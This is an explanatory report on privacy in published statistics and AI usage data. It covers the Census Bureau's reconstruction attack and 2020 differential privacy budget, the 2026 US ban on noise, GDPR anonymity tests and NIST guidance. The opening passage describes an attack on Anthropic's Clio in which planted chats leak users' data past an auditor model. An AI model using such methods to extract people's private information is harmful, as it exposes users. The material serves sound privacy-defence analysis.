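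The review is less reassuring, because the auditor model detected none of the leaks in the experiments and the disguised version of the attack is meant to look ordinary to a human reader. Anthropic's definition of harm now also covers the attack's result, since it includes learning that an identifiable person has a serious medical condition even if that fact does not appear in the data.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from privacy researchers at Imperial College London. They had two weeks, the published clusters and $1,000 in Claude credits. They couldn't identify any user, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This supports the claim that the released data are safe against someone who only reads them. It provides little evidence about attacks that use planted chats, because the researchers received finished clusters and couldn't plant chats themselves. Anthropic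 plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. An attacker would then have to plant more chats, but could still supply all the conversations in a cluster except one.

### Google's interest, and a possible successor

Kairouz, who works at Google, co-wrote both the attack on Clio and the paper on Urania, and so has a stake in the comparison. *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, a talk by Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) on applying Urania in real settings, also lists Kairouz as an author. But the test conditions were unfavourable to Urania, and Annamalai and colleagues published their code. They also argue that systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, including the one Google used for a 2026 study of Gemini, are open to similar attacks, though they haven't tried attacking any of these systems.

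Urania's poor coverage remains the main practical reason to prefer a system like Clio, but the poor coverage may come partly from Urania's design rather than from the noise. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), another Google paper with Kairouz as an author, argues that cluster summaries can't answer questions that combine several facts, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. Its system starts from the questions analysts want to ask. It sorts each conversation into categories, then publishes a synthetic table with similar statistics under differential privacy. On WildChat, it answered factual questions about the data correctly 12.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier method, averaged over the privacy budgets tested.

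If that gain also appears on company data, a budget well below 25 might produce results analysts would use, though the guarantee would still cover only one record at a time.

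## The 2020 US census: a budget informed by a reconstruction attack

Anthropic tested Clio mainly for accidental leaks, but the US Census Bureau went further and attacked its own published statistics. It rebuilt individual records from the 2010 census tables, concluded that its old protection had failed, and released the 2020 results with differential privacy. It also published its code, its budget and much of the reasoning behind both. The Bureau replaced its old method because of the attack, but accuracy targets did more to determine the final epsilon.

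### Why the Bureau trusted swapping

The law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. But states need its population counts for very small areas, because they build voting districts out of census blocks. In 2010 a block had 29 residents on average, and some had only one.

*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) describes how the Census Bureau protected respondents in earlier censuses. Up to 1980, it left out tables that covered too few people. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau realised that the omissions didn't fully protect people. From 1990, it swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. By 2010, it was more likely to swap households that stood out, for instance in small blocks or among neighbours of another race. It matched each one with a household in a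 nearby area that had the same number of people and adults, so every block kept its exact population. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret.

The Census Bureau didn't consider swapping enough to protect individual records, so when it published a file of them, it included only a sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents. But it published tables for single blocks from the same swapped data, assuming that aggregation would hide individuals. The 2010 census produced about 150 billion statistics on 309 million people. If someone could reconstruct the records from those tables, the stricter rule for publishing records would be pointless.

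### Solving for the residents of a block

Suppose a block has four residents. One table gives their sexes and ages: a man in his 30s, a woman in her 30s, a woman in her 70s and a boy of 17. Another shows that three are White and one is Asian, but no table shows which. Let m, w, o and b stand for the man, the younger woman, the older woman and the boy, and let each equal 1 if that person is Asian and 0 if not. A few more counts settle the matter:

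- One resident is Asian: m + w + o + b = 1.
- One adult is Asian: m + w + o = 1, so b = 0.
- One female resident is Asian: w + o = 1, so m = 0.
- No resident over 65 is Asian: o = 0, so w = 1.

The Asian resident is the woman in her 30s. Without the last count, two solutions would remain. Each extra table can rule out more solutions.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual records for the whole country from 34 of the published tables. Every statistic in those tables is a sum of unknown whole numbers, and commercial optimisation software searched for records that fitted all the sums. Two tables together gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups in every block, so only race, Hispanic origin and exact age within each group remained to be worked out.

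The team then checked how far any other solution could differ from the one it had found. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution when ages were grouped. One of these blocks, in Alabama, has 16 residents, and the tables determine the sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin of every one. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the records could differ between the team's solution and any other. An attacker can run the same check with public data to learn which blocks the solution gets exactly right.

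The attack reconstructs the records as they stood after swapping, some of which differ from the original answers. When Abowd and colleagues compared the reconstruction with those answers, 91.9% of records agreed on block, sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the main target of swapping, 74.0% agreed. Requiring age to match to the year lowers the national share from 91.9% to 46.6%.

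### Matching records to names

Reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker needs another file with names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to identify people. The attacker looks in that file for a person with the same block, sex and age as a reconstructed record, then copies the record's race and Hispanic origin to that person's entry.

Abowd and colleagues tried this with two files. The first combined data the Bureau had bought from four commercial providers around 2010. It gave 166 million matches, of which 68 million, or 41%, had the right race and Hispanic origin for the right person. The commercial data were poor, with only 37% of the records agreeing with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. The second file took this information from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent data. It gave 268 million matches, of which 209 million, or 78%, were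 right.

An earlier version of the experiment had estimated roughly 180 million correct matches with the better file, or 58% of the population. Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, described those results in court as "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

### How many matches guessing would produce

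Ruggles and Van Riper replied that the Bureau had run the equivalent of a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated how many matches would occur by chance and concluded that chance explained most of the Bureau's matches. Ruggles later defended the paper, repeating that the reconstructed data differ little from a chance baseline. Francis made the same argument in 2022 with actual census data. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* calls the procedure a "simple inference non-attack" because it uses only inferences that census data are supposed to allow.

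In the block of four, guessing "White" for everyone is right three times out of four. Abowd and colleagues later added two such baselines. One assigns everybody the block's most common combination of race and Hispanic origin, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's mix. The table shows the percentage of matches that were right:

| Source of race and Hispanic origin | Everyone, commercial file | Everyone, better file | Exposed minority residents, commercial file |
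|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% |
| Most common combination | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% |
| Proportional guess | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% |

The critics were right about the headline numbers. With the commercial file, a simple guess does better than the reconstruction. Most of the 209 million correct matches therefore show only that neighbours tend to be alike, which an attacker could learn without the target's own census answers.

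The last column, the Bureau's reply, covers people who live in blocks with only one possible solution, are the only person of their sex and age group there, and differ from the block's most common race and Hispanic origin. If such a person hadn't taken part in the census, there would be no record to match. Guessing the most common combination is wrong for this group almost by definition, so the proportional guess is the fairer comparison, and 95% against 21% is a large difference. The 95% differs somewhat from the confidence an attacker could have, because the group is defined by people's true answers and an attacker sees only the reconstructed ones.

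The group is also small. The commercial file contained 908,000 such people, and the attack was right about 560,000 of them. With the better file, the group has 3.4 million members. The paper's abstract describes them as people whose answers an attacker can infer, but the attack matched 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million, or 0.7% of the population.

Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities, so another reconstruction can refute any claimed match. He and Domingo-Ferrer continued the argument in 2023. The check for other solutions answers most of it, because the objection depends on how much the reconstructions differ rather than how many there are, and for 97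 million people they all give the same age group, race and Hispanic origin. The objection still partly holds in the other blocks, where an attacker can't be sure which reconstruction is right.

Ruggles also argued that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. Most of the records are wrong if ages must match to the year, but not if matching age groups is enough. Age groups are often enough, because 44% of Americans were the only person of their sex and age in their block. Abowd and colleagues refer readers to Jarmin and colleagues (2023) for a fuller reply to several of these critics.

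The attack showed that, for much of the country, the 2010 tables were equivalent to the individual records the Bureau had refused to publish. It also exposed the race and Hispanic origin of a fairly small group almost as well as publishing those records would have. It didn't show that 209 million people had lost any privacy. Abowd and colleagues suggest that a larger attack could reveal more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. This is plausible, and such facts would be far harder to guess, but they didn't reconstruct households.

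### How epsilon rose from 0.25 to 19.61

In 2017 the Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee saw the first reconstruction results and decided the 2020 census needed stronger protection. The committee later set the budget. For years the Bureau released demonstration data, made by running the new system on the 2010 answers, so users could compare the results with the published 2010 figures.

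| Release | Epsilon for people | Epsilon for housing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 test census | not given | not given | 0.25 |
| Demonstrations, October 2019 and May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Demonstrations, September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Main demonstration, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau explains in *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) that it had held the budget roughly constant to make improvements in the algorithm visible. The budgets before 2021 therefore weren't serious proposals.

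That algorithm, TopDown, adds noise to counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, and each level uses part of the budget. It then adjusts the counts, working down from the nation, so that each area's total equals the sum of the smaller areas within it. If it added noise only to blocks, the errors would accumulate in the totals for larger areas.

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes the search that led to the April budget. The main target concerned the largest racial or ethnic group in each area. In at least 95% of areas, its share of the population had to stay within five percentage points of the share in the original data. The search used ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, because contributions to ρ simply add up:

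1. For each geographic level, find the smallest ρ that meets the target when every other level has no noise.
2. Set the national and state budgets to these values and raise them in proportion until the target is met again.
3. Add the county's value, raise the three budgets together, and continue down to the blocks.

The result was a total ρ of 1.095, which is the basis for the epsilon of 12.2. Tuning took several months and over 600 full runs. The Bureau tuned only on 2010 data, because settings chosen by looking at the 2020 answers would themselves leak information about those answers.

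Users who examined the April data wanted better figures for towns, tribal areas, race and ethnicity, and vacant housing. On 8 June 2021 the committee raised the budget to ε = 19.61 (ρ = 2.63). The Census Bureau (2021) also reports rejecting a request for nearly perfect counts in every block. With the final settings, places with 200 to 249 residents met the five-point target, although the original aim was to meet it for places with at least 500.

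The committee also redistributed the budget among geographic levels. In the tables about people, the share of ρ for states rose from 15% to 35% and the share for block groups rose from 17% to 31%, while the share for blocks fell from 51% to 4%.

The published search sets no limit on an attack's success. According to Ted is writing things, the Bureau's attack informed both the initial decision to use differential privacy and the production settings. When the committee approved the settings for a more detailed demographic file in October 2022, its material included results from the attack. But the redistricting search was for the smallest budget that was accurate enough, and the committee then chose a higher one because users wanted more accuracy. This is close to what De Fondeville calls a utility-first strategy, with the attack as a check on the result.

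### What the final budget guarantees

For the tables about people, an epsilon of 17.14 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 28 million, so a suspicion of 10% could rise to 99.99997%. Terada and colleagues calculated an equivalent epsilon of 4.25 for the census at an FPR of 1%, which is more informative but still allows a TPR of 70%.

The guarantee is stronger for some facts about a person than for others. Suppose an attacker knows everything about someone except which block of their block group they live in. Moving that person to a neighbouring block changes only the block-level counts, which received 4% of ρ. At the Bureau's delta of 10⁻¹⁰, that share converts to an epsilon of about 2.9, so a 10% suspicion that the person lives in a particular block can rise to about two thirds. Under the April settings, this epsilon was about 7.1. The committee therefore improved this protection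 while increasing the total budget.

Race is different, because it affects counts at every level. Adding up the shares of the counts that involve race gives a ρ of about 1.0 and an epsilon of about 10. At that epsilon, a 10% suspicion can rise to 99.96%. The proof therefore guarantees almost no protection for race, the attribute that the Bureau's attack had exposed.

The privacy guarantee doesn't cover every published figure. The Bureau added no noise to state populations, the number of housing units in each block, or the number and type of occupied institutions such as prisons and dormitories. The later demographic file used additional budget, so the total for the census is more than 19.61. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of how the algorithm affects redistricting, calls the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

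### The same attack against the new system

Abowd and colleagues repeated their attack after applying several different protections to the 2010 answers. For the 2020 system, they used the final settings of the detailed demographic file. The last column again covers the exposed minority residents in the commercial file.

| Protection | Reconstructed records that agree with the original answers | Matches that were right |
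|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.4% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 91.1% | 98.2% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.7% |

The 2020 system cut the attack's success rate to that of the proportional guess, 20.9%. Swapping half of all households left the rate much higher and distorted most statistics more. Abowd and Hawes report another test, in which an enhanced form of swapping changed the number of people aged 18 to 64 in a county by 494 on average, compared with 13 for differential privacy. Returning to the suppression rules of 1980 would have removed up to 88% of the block-level redistricting tables. Even so, Johnson and Bowen report in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that a Commerce Department order of June 2026 would bar noise and leave the Bureau with suppression and coarser categories.

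The 21.7% comes from one attack, which wasn't designed for this system. The reconstruction treats every published count as exact, which made sense for the 2010 tables. A better attack on the 2020 data would account for the known noise distribution and look for the most probable records. The test also used 2010 answers and commercial data from around 2010, and Abowd and colleagues note that better outside data existed by 2020. The first version of their paper, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), acknowledges that the new algorithms may be vulnerable to undiscovered attacks, and the epsilon of about 10 for race wouldn't stop one.

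### Errors in small places

The final settings, applied to the 2010 data, changed a county's population by fewer than 2 people on average and a block's by about 5. The Bureau estimates that the ordinary error of a census, from missed people and similar problems, is about 960 people per county and 6 per block. The added noise is trivial for a county but nearly as large as the existing error for a block. Blocks with housing had an average of 56 residents in 2020.

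The errors are also biased. TopDown has to output one record per person, so it can't publish a negative count. If a block has no residents and the noise is −3, the published figure is 0, but if the noise is +3, it can be 3. Empty blocks in the 2010 data gained 2.7 fictitious residents on average. The totals of larger areas constrain the block counts, so populous blocks tend to lose a few people to compensate. Abowd and Hawes attribute this bias to the Bureau's requirement that the output look like individual records, so part of the error came from fitting differential privacy into an old publishing system.

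Kenny and colleagues criticised the system in a 2021 study of redistricting. Jarmin and colleagues replied that the study confused what census data reveal about a community with what they reveal through one person's answers. This is a good answer on privacy, but it doesn't address accuracy, for which the Bureau relies on its own tests. In those tests, congressional and state legislative districts met the five-point target, as did all 73 examples that the Justice Department supplied, many of them small. Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022) also found the new system about as useful as swapping for redistricting. They added that swapping places a heavier privacy burden on minorities.

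Critics outside the Bureau could compare the demonstration data only with the published 2010 figures. Some of the differences they found came from swapping in the 2010 data, as the Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* points out. The size of the error from swapping is still confidential, so nobody outside the Bureau can work out how much accuracy small places lost when differential privacy replaced swapping.

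## What laws and official guidance require: the 2026 US order and European tests of anonymity

On 4 June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau, banned the use of noise in all the Bureau's new statistics, so the Bureau currently can't use it in the 2030 census. European law doesn't ban any method, but anyone who calls data anonymous has to consider how attackers might identify people, including with technology that is still developing.

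### What the order bans

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, covers the public statistics of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It divides privacy protections into three categories:

- Coarsening publishes less detail, for example by rounding, merging groups or giving ranges.
- Suppression withholds particular values.
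- Noise infusion changes a dataset by adding random values to some entries.

The agencies must use coarsening where they can. They may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would largely spoil the product. They may not add noise to any product.

The order names no individual techniques. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), Bureau leaders read the ban as covering data swapping and formally private methods such as differential privacy. Under that reading, the Bureau can't go back to the swapping it used in 2010. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* adds synthetic data to the list.

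The department gives accuracy as its reason. Its "primary objective" is to give the public accurate and objective information, and the Bureau's account mentions concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. That complaint is reasonable for census blocks, where the added noise was nearly as large as the ordinary error of a census. But coarsening also causes errors. Rounding a count to the nearest ten changes it by 2.5 on average if all last digits are equally common. At an epsilon of 1, the noise on the hospital's count changes it by 1 on average, but occasionally by more than 5, which rounding never does.

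Coarsening and suppression by fixed rules also can't provide differential privacy. Suppose the hospital rounds its count to the nearest ten, with halves going up, so 124 becomes 120 and 125 becomes 130. An attacker who knows of 124 patients with the diagnosis and sees 130 can be certain that the target is the 125th. The probability of publishing 130 is 1 with the target in the data and 0 without, so with delta at zero the definition would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which no epsilon satisfies. Any fixed rule whose output ever depends on one person has this problem.

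The order removes a provable bound from only some statistical products. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post that many other leading researchers also signed, lists the methods the order bans. Differential privacy had protected a product on commuting patterns since 2008, as well as the 2020 census. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators had used a simpler kind of noise since 2002. For the American Community Survey (ACS), the main source of detailed local data between censuses, the Census Bureau had earlier told users that the science for a comprehensive formally private method didn't yet exist. For products like the Indicators and the ACS, the order replaces one method without a provable bound with another.

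### Recovering one brewery's workforce

Coarsening data by merging groups can fail to protect privacy even against a reader with no special knowledge. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), who spent nearly 17 years at the Census Bureau, uses breweries as an example. If a county has one brewery, publishing the exact number of brewery workers there reveals that firm's workforce. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own workers and learn the competitor's number. An agency can withhold the figure, but then someone thinking of opening a brewery there knows less about the local market.

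Dwork and the co-signers extend the example to a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The agency never publishes a figure for a single firm, only totals for larger groups. Suppose the true numbers of workers are these:

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Town total |
|---|---|---|---|
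| North Bend | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| South Bend | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| County total | 65 | 27 | |

A reader who sees only the four totals can't work out the rest. If every firm has at least one worker, the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 26 to 51. Now add a fifth total, 55, for the two publicly owned firms. Let n be the number of workers at the North Bend brewery. The North Bend bottler then has 52 − n and the South Bend bottler has 55 − n, and together the bottlers have 27:

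(52 − n) + (55 − n) = 27, so n = 40

The other three workforces can be found by subtraction. Each of the five totals covers two firms, so a rule against publishing figures for single firms would have allowed all five. The Census Bureau reconstructed its 2010 records in the same way, using billions of totals.

Rounding, which the order also allows, protects the brewery better. If the agency rounds all five totals to the nearest 5, it publishes 50, 40, 65, 25 and 55, and the brewery could have anywhere from 37 to 43 workers. In County Business Patterns, the annual data on which Goldschlag based his example, the Bureau added noise by multiplying each firm's employment by a random number close to 1 before adding up the totals. If this changes each firm's figure by at most 10%, solving the equations gives between 36 and 44 workers for the brewery. In this small example, rounding protects the brewery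 about as well as the banned noise method.

The example therefore shows that merging groups is unreliable, but not that coarsening must always fail. Each further table can narrow the range of 37 to 43, and rounding has no equivalent of composition that the agency could use to calculate how much protection is left after a thousand tables. The agency has to check combinations of tables itself, including combinations with data that other people publish later.

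### Objections to the order

Dwork and the co-signers expect the order to result in less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. They also say that the order came from political interest and bypassed legally required procedures. The Census Project reports that such orders are internal directives and don't normally require a public comment period, but that many data users thought this process was inadequate for so large a change. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls the override of the agencies' technical judgement unprecedented, as far as its authors know.

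As evidence of the motive, Dwork and the co-signers cite a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, an organisation founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought. The group said differential privacy would make it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status, even if the census asked about it. Dwork and the co-signers reply that the law requires hiding such facts about individuals. The complaint is alarming, but it only shows what one influential group wanted and doesn't establish why the department acted. The order itself mentions only accuracy and balance.

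The order can't override the confidentiality law and includes a clause to that effect. Title 13 of the US Code still prohibits the Bureau from publishing anything from which a particular person's or firm's data "can be identified". The agencies must get a legal evaluation of each product before releasing it. If coarsening doesn't protect a table well enough, the lawful choice is to withhold it.

For this reason Goldschlag expects the ban to reduce how much data agencies publish. He agrees that agencies tend to be too cautious. In 2022, for example, the Bureau planned to more than double a population threshold for withholding data in a major survey, but dropped the plan after users objected. Still, he thinks agencies will publish less if they lose a tool while the law and their cautious culture stay the same. Desfontaines makes the same point in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical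 data products*, arguing that the trade-off between detail and privacy remains when the tools for managing it are gone.

### Effects up to December 2026

The order's first visible effect was to delay the 2025 one-year ACS estimates. On 4 August the Bureau said it couldn't yet give a release date because it was still assessing the order and looking for methods that complied, according to the Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data*. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce in September to protest.

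The estimates came out on 29 October, so the indefinite delay that some had feared did not happen for this product. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) describes the estimates as the first ACS release under the new policy. The Census Bureau (2026) kept the previous year's minimum area populations of 65,000 for the full tables and 20,000 for simplified ones. These thresholds don't show whether the tables lost detail in other ways.

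The five-year estimates will be a harder test, because they cover much smaller places. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027.

Other changes will take longer. In its account of the policy, the Census Bureau expects these effects:

| Product | Expected change |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Demonstration product in mid-2027, for public comment |
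| ACS | Gradual change of methods, complete by 2029 |
| Most economic indicators | None, since they already use suppression |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Alternatives to noise under study |
| Workforce data from state records | Noise continues where agreements with states require it, until they are updated |

The ban also has exceptions. Data already published, including the 2020 census, stay as they are. The Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Outside researchers working in its secure data centres may use other methods, and so may employees writing working papers in their own name.

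Small places could lose the most detail. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), written for an association of data users, gives the example of Kansas, where publishing even county figures could be difficult because 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents. Schools that plan with the number of children at each age might get only five- or ten-year age groups. The Bureau agrees that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

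The mid-2027 demonstration should show how much detail the 2030 census would lose. A useful version would also test whether an attack could reconstruct records from the coarsened tables. The Bureau already has the software for this and ran it on the 2010 data. The order doesn't require such a test, though the Bureau lists better assessment of disclosure risks among its aims for 2030. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) notes that a new administration could revoke the order before the census, but by then the Bureau will have spent key years of preparation on other methods.

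### "Means reasonably likely to be used"

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. If a dataset or model counts as personal data, whoever holds it needs a legal basis for using it and may have to answer requests to see or delete it.

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether data are anonymous depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, by the data's holder or by somebody else. The relevant factors include cost, time, the technology available when the data are processed, and technological developments.

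This attacker is much weaker than the one in the definition of differential privacy. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice held that a means of identifying someone isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it needn't be zero.

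The reference to technological developments means that a holder can't consider only the attacks that exist on the day of release. In a 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data, issued under the GDPR's predecessor, EU regulators said that how far ahead to look depends on how long the data will be kept. An organisation that will keep data for a month need only consider attacks that are feasible within that month, but one that will keep it for ten years should consider that identification may become possible in the ninth. This works well for a file on a company's own server, but a published table or a downloadable model has no end date because nobody can delete the copies.

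A 2014 opinion by the same regulators divides the risk into three: singling out one person's record, linking records about the same person, and inferring facts about someone. Its summary table treats k-anonymity as removing the first risk, but says only that differential privacy may do so. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim (2020) reached nearly the opposite result in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*. In their version, the attacker sees the published output and tries to write a description that fits exactly one person in the data. Some descriptions succeed by luck. Among 365 random people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one with a probability of about

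365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so specific that they would almost never fit anyone by chance. They prove that differential privacy leaves an attacker almost no chance of finding such a description. With k-anonymity, an attacker can take a very specific published description of a group of k people and add a random detail that fits one person in k on average, which isolates one member about 37% of the time.

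The inference criterion is harder to reconcile with differential privacy. No epsilon prevents someone from using general patterns to infer facts such as Alice's risk of lung disease. Under a strict reading, almost any useful medical statistic would be personal data, which can't be what the regulators intended.

### A court ruling and a proposed amendment

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice considered comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had collected from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The Board replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The Court held that coded data may be personal data for one holder but anonymous for another who has no reasonable way to identify the people. But the Board's duty to inform people about who would receive their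 data depended on its own position when it collected the data, and the Board had the key.

Under the ruling, whether data counts as anonymous depends on who holds it. A hospital that sends coded records to one research partner, under a contract and with security controls, can argue that the partner can't identify anyone. That argument is much weaker for a model that anybody can download, because the possible recipients include people with extra information and the skill to use it.

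In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. Information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. It also wouldn't become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might have such means. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators not to adopt this change to the definition.

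Their concern seems justified where data will spread. The current test covers other people's means as well as the holder's, so an organisation has some reason to consider later attackers. The proposed wording would weaken that reason if the organisation couldn't carry out the attack itself.

### When an AI model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that whether a trained model contains personal data must be decided case by case, because training data can sometimes be extracted from a model. The Board thereby disagreed with Hamburg's data protection authority, which had argued in a discussion paper earlier that year that large language models hold no personal data. Hamburg's reasoning was that such models store fragments of words and the relationships between them, without information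 about identifiable people.

For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant, taking account of all the means reasonably likely to be used:

1. The likelihood that someone can extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model.
2. The likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident.

The Board applies this to "any data subject", so a low average risk isn't enough if a few records are far more exposed than the rest, as they were in Aerni and colleagues' tests.

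The opinion lists attacks that developers could test: membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. Regulators should consider how many tests a developer ran, how often and how well. They should also look at the model's design, including the choice of training data, any use of differential privacy and any output filters. The Board expects records of who ran the tests, when, how and with what results.

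It also correctly concludes that passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. InstaHide and MemGuard would have passed such tests when they first appeared, but later attacks broke both.

But the opinion gives developers no guidance on attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also doesn't require a provable bound, specify an acceptable epsilon, or define "insignificant" numerically. Whether VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 per text sequence is strict enough depends on what a sequence contains and how many sequences are about the same person.

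### The motivated intruder

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In anonymisation guidance updated in 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, recommends testing whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. The intruder has no prior knowledge of the target but is reasonably competent and determined. They can search the internet, libraries and public records, and can ask people who might know more. The test doesn't normally assume that they have specialist skills or equipment, or that they will break the law.

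An organisation can hire people to play this part, which makes the test concrete and fairly cheap. It should catch the mistakes behind many real leaks, such as publishing an unusual job title next to the name of a small town. It is much less suitable for assessing attacks that require specialist skills, such as LiRA or the census reconstruction.

The tools an ordinary intruder can use also change. When the regulator first published the test in 2012, writing code to link two files or solve a system of equations was a specialist skill. Anyone with a capable chatbot can now get help with both. Organisations therefore need to repeat the test, because a pass from several years ago is weak evidence of anonymity today.

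Assuming that the intruder has no prior knowledge also understates the risk for medical data. The people most interested in a patient's diagnosis are often relatives, colleagues or former partners, who already know the patient's age, address and some symptoms. A hospital that uses the test should give that kind of information to the people playing the intruder.

### NIST's guidance on differential privacy claims

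NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, publishes the most detailed official advice on evaluating noise. It issued its final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, SP 800-226, in March 2025. The June 2026 ban covers only two other Commerce agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so it doesn't affect NIST's advice to everyone else.

NIST arranges the things an evaluator should check as a pyramid. The top level contains epsilon and the unit of privacy, the direct measures of the guarantee. The middle level contains factors that can undermine it, such as errors in the algorithm or its code. The bottom level contains security, access to the raw data and how the organisation collected them. Each level depends on those beneath it, so a hospital that publishes a count at an epsilon of 0.1 does not protect its patients if it leaves their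 files on an open server.

Checking every level is useful because real guarantees have failed at different levels. The batch-size error was in the code, and Apple's weakness was in the unit of privacy.

NIST doesn't set one epsilon for all uses. Smaller values give stronger guarantees, and the right choice depends on the data, the purpose and the other protections. This is sensible, but epsilon remains a policy choice for each organisation, roughly as Dwork and colleagues left it in 2006. The guidance is more helpful for rejecting a bad claim than for choosing epsilon. It is also voluntary, and it applies only once someone has decided to use differential privacy.

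### A bound, a test or neither

The approaches differ most in what they require when every known attack has failed.

| Approach | Provable bound | Attack tests | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2026 | Ruled out by the ban on noise | Not required | None stated |
| GDPR and Opinion 28/2024 | Optional evidence | Expected, but only as evidence about the attacks tested | Time of processing, plus technological developments |
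| UK motivated intruder test | Not required | Recommended, with a competent non-specialist | Time of the test, so it needs repeating |
| NIST SP 800-226 | Necessary for any claim of differential privacy | Can expose errors but can't replace the proof | No end date, though later releases use more budget |

The US order doesn't specify a time period, which matters because census answers stay confidential for 72 years. Tables from the 2030 census would have to protect people from attacks invented as late as 2102. Title 13 doesn't specify how the Bureau should show that the tables will do this, and the fact that a coarsened table resists every attack in 2031 is not evidence that it will resist those of 2060.

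European law at least requires organisations to consider future technology, but regulators can enforce this only partly. If a new attack works on a model that is already public, a regulator can classify the model as personal data and fine its developer, but the people in the training data remain exposed. A developer who wants evidence that a public model will withstand new attacks therefore needs a provable bound, with an epsilon small enough to meaningfully limit an attack's success.

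## Whether to keep a provable bound when known attacks fail

The case for keeping a provable bound after every known attack has failed rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a public release.
2. Attackers gain better methods, more computing power and more side information over time.
3. A test provides evidence only about the attacks that the testers tried.
4. A differential privacy bound holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented, and doesn't depend on any calculation being too hard.

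A hospital that publishes a model because known attacks failed against it is assuming that nobody will find a much better attack while its patients are alive. If that assumption is wrong, a provable bound still limits how much any attack can learn from a patient's record. This is a reason to keep a bound, but it doesn't show how small epsilon should be, and a bound with a large epsilon guarantees little.

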